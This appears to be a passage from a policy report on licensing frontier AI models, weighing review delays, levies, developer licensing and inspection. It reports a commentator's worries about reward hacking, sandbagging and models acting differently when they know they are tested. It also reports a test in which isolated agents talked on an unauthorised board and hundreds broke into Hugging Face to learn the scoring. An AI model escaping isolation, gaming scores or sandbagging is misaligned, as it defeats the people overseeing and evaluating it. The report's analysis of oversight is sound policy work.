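| High-rise buildings (BSR) | Applicants | Hourly fee | 12 weeks for a new building | 20 weeks, down from 43 | Slow team set-up, few inspectors, poor applications | Unknown until buildings reach final inspection |
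| Brokers and banks | Supervised firms | Levies on revenue or assets | None for products | No product approval | Not applicable | Missed the Stanford fraud; leniency towards Washington Mutual |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers | Levy with no formula yet | None for review | No approval needed | Not applicable | No record yet |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Developers; taxpayers for most government work | Registration fee; developers hire verifiers | Verifier reports every six months | Not in force | Probable shortage of verifiers | No record yet |
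| Online platforms (EU) | Large platforms | Users, capped by profit | None before launch | No approval needed | Not applicable | Not measured |

As in these cases, an applicant for a frontier model licence would know the product better than the reviewer and could not sell it without the regulator's consent. Frontier AI resembles these cases less in its speed of development, the number of firms that could pay fees, and what a review can establish.

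### How much changes during a review

METR measures progress by the length of the tasks a model can complete. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50 percent time horizon as the task length, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which the model should succeed half the time. METR uses more than a hundred software tasks for these measurements.

METR's original chart showed the time horizon doubling every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). At that rate, it would double 2.5 times during a 10-month drug review and 4.5 times during the 18 months the NRC now has to review a new reactor. METR (2026) also estimates slower rates, with the horizon doubling every 131 days for models since 2023 and every 197 days for its whole series. The table shows how many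 times longer the horizon would be at the end of a review.

| Doubling time | 30-day review | 10-month review | 18-month review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four months | 1.2 times | 5.7 times | 23 times |
| 131 days | 1.2 times | 5.0 times | 18 times |
| 197 days | 1.1 times | 2.9 times | 6.9 times |

The choice of tasks affects these estimates. With an older set of tasks, METR had estimated the doubling time since 2023 at 165 days, with an uncertainty range of 129 to 211 days.

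Progress may also be slower on real work than on benchmarks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that benchmark tasks are tidier than the tasks people do at work. He finds that the time horizon at 80 percent reliability on OpenAI's internal tasks grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend would predict.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* gives figures for lower success rates. In March, the company's agents succeeded on 23 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. By October, they succeeded on 35 percent of tasks that would take four to eight hours. The length of task they could handle at the March success rate had therefore at least doubled in seven months. Even at that pace, a 10-month review would span about one and a half doublings.

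OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, so a 10-month review starting that day would have ended in June 2026. By then OpenAI had released GPT-5.1, 5.2, 5.3 Codex, 5.4 and 5.5. The regulator would have approved GPT-5 while its five successors were still waiting for approval.

### What a wait does to a lead

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines more than 50 benchmarks into one index and records which model leads it. Between February 2024 and June 2026, 17 models took the lead, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks. GPT-4 had earlier led for almost a year. A 30-day review would take up about 60 percent of a seven-week lead, and the 60-day maximum in Gottheimer and Lawler's bill would outlast it. Epoch counts even a tiny improvement as a change of leader, so leads would last somewhat longer if only clear improvements counted.

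A developer keeps its lead if its rivals have to wait equally long for review. If developer A finishes a model 49 days before developer B and both wait 30 days, A still leads by 49 days, though customers get both models a month later. If only A has to wait, its lead falls to 19 days. If A alone faces a 10-month review, about six other models could take the lead before A's model goes on sale.

Developers therefore have more reason to object to uneven coverage and unpredictable waits than to a short review that applies to everyone. Google wanted its proposed standards body to cover foreign models too, which would help equalise waits between domestic and foreign developers. That rule would be hard to enforce on an open model that anyone can download from abroad.

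### A $200 million regulator

A regulator with an annual budget of $200 million would have 20 times as much money as CAISI. If five developers split the cost equally, each would pay $40 million a year.

A $40 million levy would be small for a leading developer such as Anthropic, which had $16.3 billion in revenue in the first half of 2026, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026). Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* notes that the company left its run rate, the annualised value of recent revenue, blank in its stock market filing. But it reported $11.56 billion in revenue for the second quarter, equivalent to about $46 billion a year. The levy would take less than 0.1 percent of that, or about eight hours of revenue.

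The same accounts show a problem with using profit to cap fees, as the EU does, because a paper loss could reduce the fee to zero. Anthropic reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the half-year, but $72.4 billion of it came from non-cash changes in the value of convertible notes and similar instruments. In the second quarter, the company made an operating profit of $974 million.

If a tenth of Anthropic's revenue depended on having its newest model on sale, a 30-day delay would cost it about $380 million, more than nine times its yearly share of the levy. Large developers would therefore probably accept a higher fee for a faster review, as drug companies did in 1992.

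If a start-up with $50 million in revenue became the sixth company and the regulator still split the cost equally, each company would pay $33 million, which is two-thirds of the start-up's revenue. If the regulator instead split the cost in proportion to revenue and the six companies earned $200 billion between them, the start-up would pay only $50,000. But waiting for the review could still ruin a start-up. One that spends $20 million a month and has no other product would need $200 million to survive a 10-month review, and an exemption from the fee would do little to help with that.

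The biggest weakness of this budget is therefore its dependence on so few companies, each supplying a fifth of it.

### A product that keeps changing

A drug company cannot freely alter its formula after approval, and a reactor owner needs permission for major changes to the plant. Reviewers in both fields can draw on decades of experience with clinical trials and safety analysis. Even so, the tests are not always settled, as in NuScale's first review, and for frontier models they usually are not.

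Developers often make new products from old models. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) points out that a developer can train a model further, combine it with others or add software that lets it use tools. A law that requires a review of each new model therefore has to specify when a changed model counts as new. A broad definition would send every small adjustment to the regulator, while a narrow one might miss a change that makes the model much more dangerous. Developers can also improve many models' answers without retraining them, by giving them more computing time for each question.

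Training compute is a poor guide to which models need review. Epoch estimates that xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took 5 × 10^26 operations to train, while GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10^25. GPT-5 scored slightly higher on Epoch's index, yet only Grok 4 would exceed the 10^26 threshold in many American laws. Epoch marks both compute estimates as speculative, which also makes the threshold harder for outsiders to apply.

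*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) traces the mismatch to a change in how developers improve their models. They used to rely mainly on scaling up pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. More recent gains have come from later stages of training and from using more computing power when the model answers. Progress from pretraining was fairly predictable, so officials could estimate roughly what a planned training run would produce. Without that predictability, a regulator would find it harder to decide whether to approve a run in advance.

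### Limits of evaluation

Testing a finished model doesn't settle what it can do. METR acknowledged in January 2026 that its tasks included few that the newest models could not complete. A model that completes almost every task may be slightly more capable than the hardest task requires, or far more capable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported in November that the abilities most useful for AI research were also getting harder to measure.

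METR's November update included longer and more open-ended tasks. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff judged useful, Newsroom America reports. In another, models were worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. These results suggest that models are weaker at judgement than at coding, where a computer can check the answer. They also suggest that a regulator cannot yet rely on AI to design its tests, so the supply of human evaluators will still limit how much it can review.

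Unlike a drug in a clinical trial, a model may also recognise that it is being tested and perform differently as a result. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, and Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* warned of reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task as intended, and sandbagging, in which it deliberately does worse than it could. He thought Astra was very good at producing what an AI grader would rate highly. This is a commentator's impression, not the result of a controlled experiment, but a regulator that used automated grading would have to investigate it.

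Anthropic warned investors that its growing use of AI in research may improve its models faster than it can develop and check safety measures, according to *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test*. If a developer's safety work falls behind, a regulator that relies on the developer's tests will too.

### The Hugging Face breach and internal use

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during a test of their hacking abilities. METR reported the following month that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to learn how the test was scored rather than to steal the answers.

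Because the breach happened during testing, a licence required only for public release would not have covered it. The relevant safeguards would have been rules on isolating test systems, monitoring agents and stopping a test that goes wrong. OpenAI reports that its documented staff time on safety and alignment rose 77 percent between January and September, and that the growth sped up after the incident. The company made this increase voluntarily and could reverse it.

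The breach also matters for government testing, because reviewers measure hacking ability by letting a model attempt to hack, sometimes with its safeguards removed. A mandatory review would therefore add another place from which a model could escape. The regulator would need to contain models at least as well as their developers do, which would add to its costs before reviews begin.

Developers can also benefit from a model while they wait for permission to release it. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, relays the point that AI companies have unreleased models more powerful than those available to the public. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Anthropic had estimated its progress at 1.7 times the earlier rate, while METR's figure on the company's own index was 1.9 because it included unreleased models.

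A developer can use a model awaiting approval to help build its successor, whereas a drug earns its maker nothing until it is approved. A slow review at release might therefore not slow AI development much, but it could widen the gap between the models that developers use internally and those that outside researchers can study.

### Pay, computing and staff

The maximum salary on the general US federal pay scale was $195,200 a year in 2025, about a fifth of what Thomas estimates a good AI engineer earns. Congress can exempt a new regulator from the scale, as it exempted the main financial regulators.

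Evaluators also need computing power. At list prices, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI agents a day in October 2026, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000. Over a year of 250 working days, that is $600,000 and $5.75 million per researcher. CAISI's $10 million budget would pay for about 17 people to use agents at the median rate, with nothing left for salaries. A regulator with 100 specialists would need $60 million a year to match the median and $575 million to match the 90th percentile.

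List prices overstate what OpenAI pays to run its own models, and an evaluator might need less computing than a researcher. But median use rose 62 percent between September and October, so a budget that the legislature sets a year ahead could soon be too small. The law could require developers to provide computing for tests, as some already do voluntarily for METR. It would need to specify how much, or a developer could limit the review by providing too little.

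Some people move into government from AI laboratories, such as Collin Burns, who came from Anthropic and briefly led CAISI. Others come from think tanks, including Ball, who joined the White House science office in 2025. Recruits from laboratories bring knowledge that is hard to acquire elsewhere, but they may have financial ties to a developer or hope to work for one later. The study of American bank examiners found no sign that hopes of a later job made them lenient. That finding may not apply to AI, because laboratories offer a much larger pay rise than banks usually do.

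Shares in AI companies also complicate recruitment. Some investors valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion in October, so an employee with one hundred-thousandth of the company would have held $15 million in stock. American law generally bars officials from deciding matters that affect their own investments. A recruit with that much stock would have to sell it or stay out of decisions about the company they know best.

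### Licensing the developer

Ball and Ramakrishnan would apply the law to companies instead of individual models. Their illustrative text covers any company that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to do so in the current one. They expect this trigger to need fewer updates than a compute threshold, because the companies at the frontier change more slowly than their models. It would also direct the government's limited expertise to the few companies that spend the most.

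Frontier AI has been compared to banking, where a failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe product risky overnight. A drug already on the market, by contrast, rarely becomes more dangerous because of something the manufacturer does. Like a bank, an AI developer can weaken a safeguard, lose a research secret to thieves or give a model new tools without releasing anything it calls a new model.

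Under Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach, a developer might have to report regularly on dangerous abilities or tendencies in any model it is training, storing or using. It might also have to report major decisions between those regular reports, such as releasing a model or changing how it trains one. These duties could cover security during tests like the one that led to the Hugging Face breach. Ball and Ramakrishnan leave open how strict the rules should be. Their examples range from disclosure to the site licences and constant inspections used for nuclear power.

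A company could try to avoid the $1 billion trigger by dividing its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labour law already have ways to treat connected companies as one, and that evasion would be obvious among so few firms. New York's act and the FRONTIER Act count affiliates' revenue as part of a developer's revenue.

Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that they have no very good answer to the objection that smaller companies may acquire dangerous capabilities with models behind the frontier. DeepSeek's V4 Pro, an open model released in April 2026, scored 149.7 on Epoch's index, almost the same as GPT-5, which was released eight months earlier. Epoch estimates that DeepSeek trained it with 9.7 × 10^24 operations, less than a tenth of the American threshold and just under the EU's. A company might therefore match last year's frontier while spending less than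 $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan recommend heavy investment in protecting critical infrastructure, which would help whether or not a regulator could reach the developer.

Withdrawing a company's licence would be much more disruptive than blocking a model. More than half of the Fortune 500 each generated at least $100,000 in revenue for Anthropic in the year to September 2026. If Anthropic were one of five equal payers, the regulator would also lose a fifth of its income by withdrawing its licence. A regulator would need smaller penalties that it could credibly use, such as suspending one training run or restricting one model.

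### Inspection and staged release

Inspectors inside a company could look for problems throughout the year instead of waiting for a license application. METR's 11-week study of Anthropic gives some idea of what this would involve. Its researchers saw data on training and computing, examined results from unreleased models and interviewed staff. Infobae reports that their understanding of what might slow the company's progress changed several times during the study. A short visit could have led them to the wrong conclusion.

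Interviews and internal data also help inspectors judge how much to trust a company's claims. In informal polls, Anthropic employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. METR treated these estimates as very weak evidence because employees had put little effort into them, and because how fast one person works doesn't determine how fast the company does.

METR worked inside Anthropic only with the company's consent. A government inspector could have a legal right to see the evidence and act on it without publishing trade secrets. A levy would also suit this work, since the cost of a permanent team doesn't depend on the number of releases. Inspectors who stay at one company for years may come to share its outlook, so the regulator would need to rotate them among developers.

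Review could also happen in stages. Salvador's *Certified Safe* proposes that the regulator monitor training and agree with the developer on requirements for release, each checked by an experiment. Estimating a model's abilities at several points during training could reveal unexpected jumps. Salvador lists unauthorised internal use among the main obstacles, and permanent inspectors would be more likely to notice it than officials who see only the final tests.

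After training a model, a developer could offer it to a small group and expand access as the developer learned more. OpenAI did this for 13 days with GPT-5.6. A limited release reveals problems that appear in ordinary work, but it can miss rare ones. If a dangerous failure occurs once in 100,000 sessions, a preview with 10,000 sessions has about a 10 percent chance of revealing it. A limited release can also miss criminal misuse, because trusted partners are less likely than the general public to attempt a crime.

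Staged release works best when the developer runs the model on its own computers and can withdraw access. It offers much less protection for an open model, because the developer cannot recall copies people have already downloaded.
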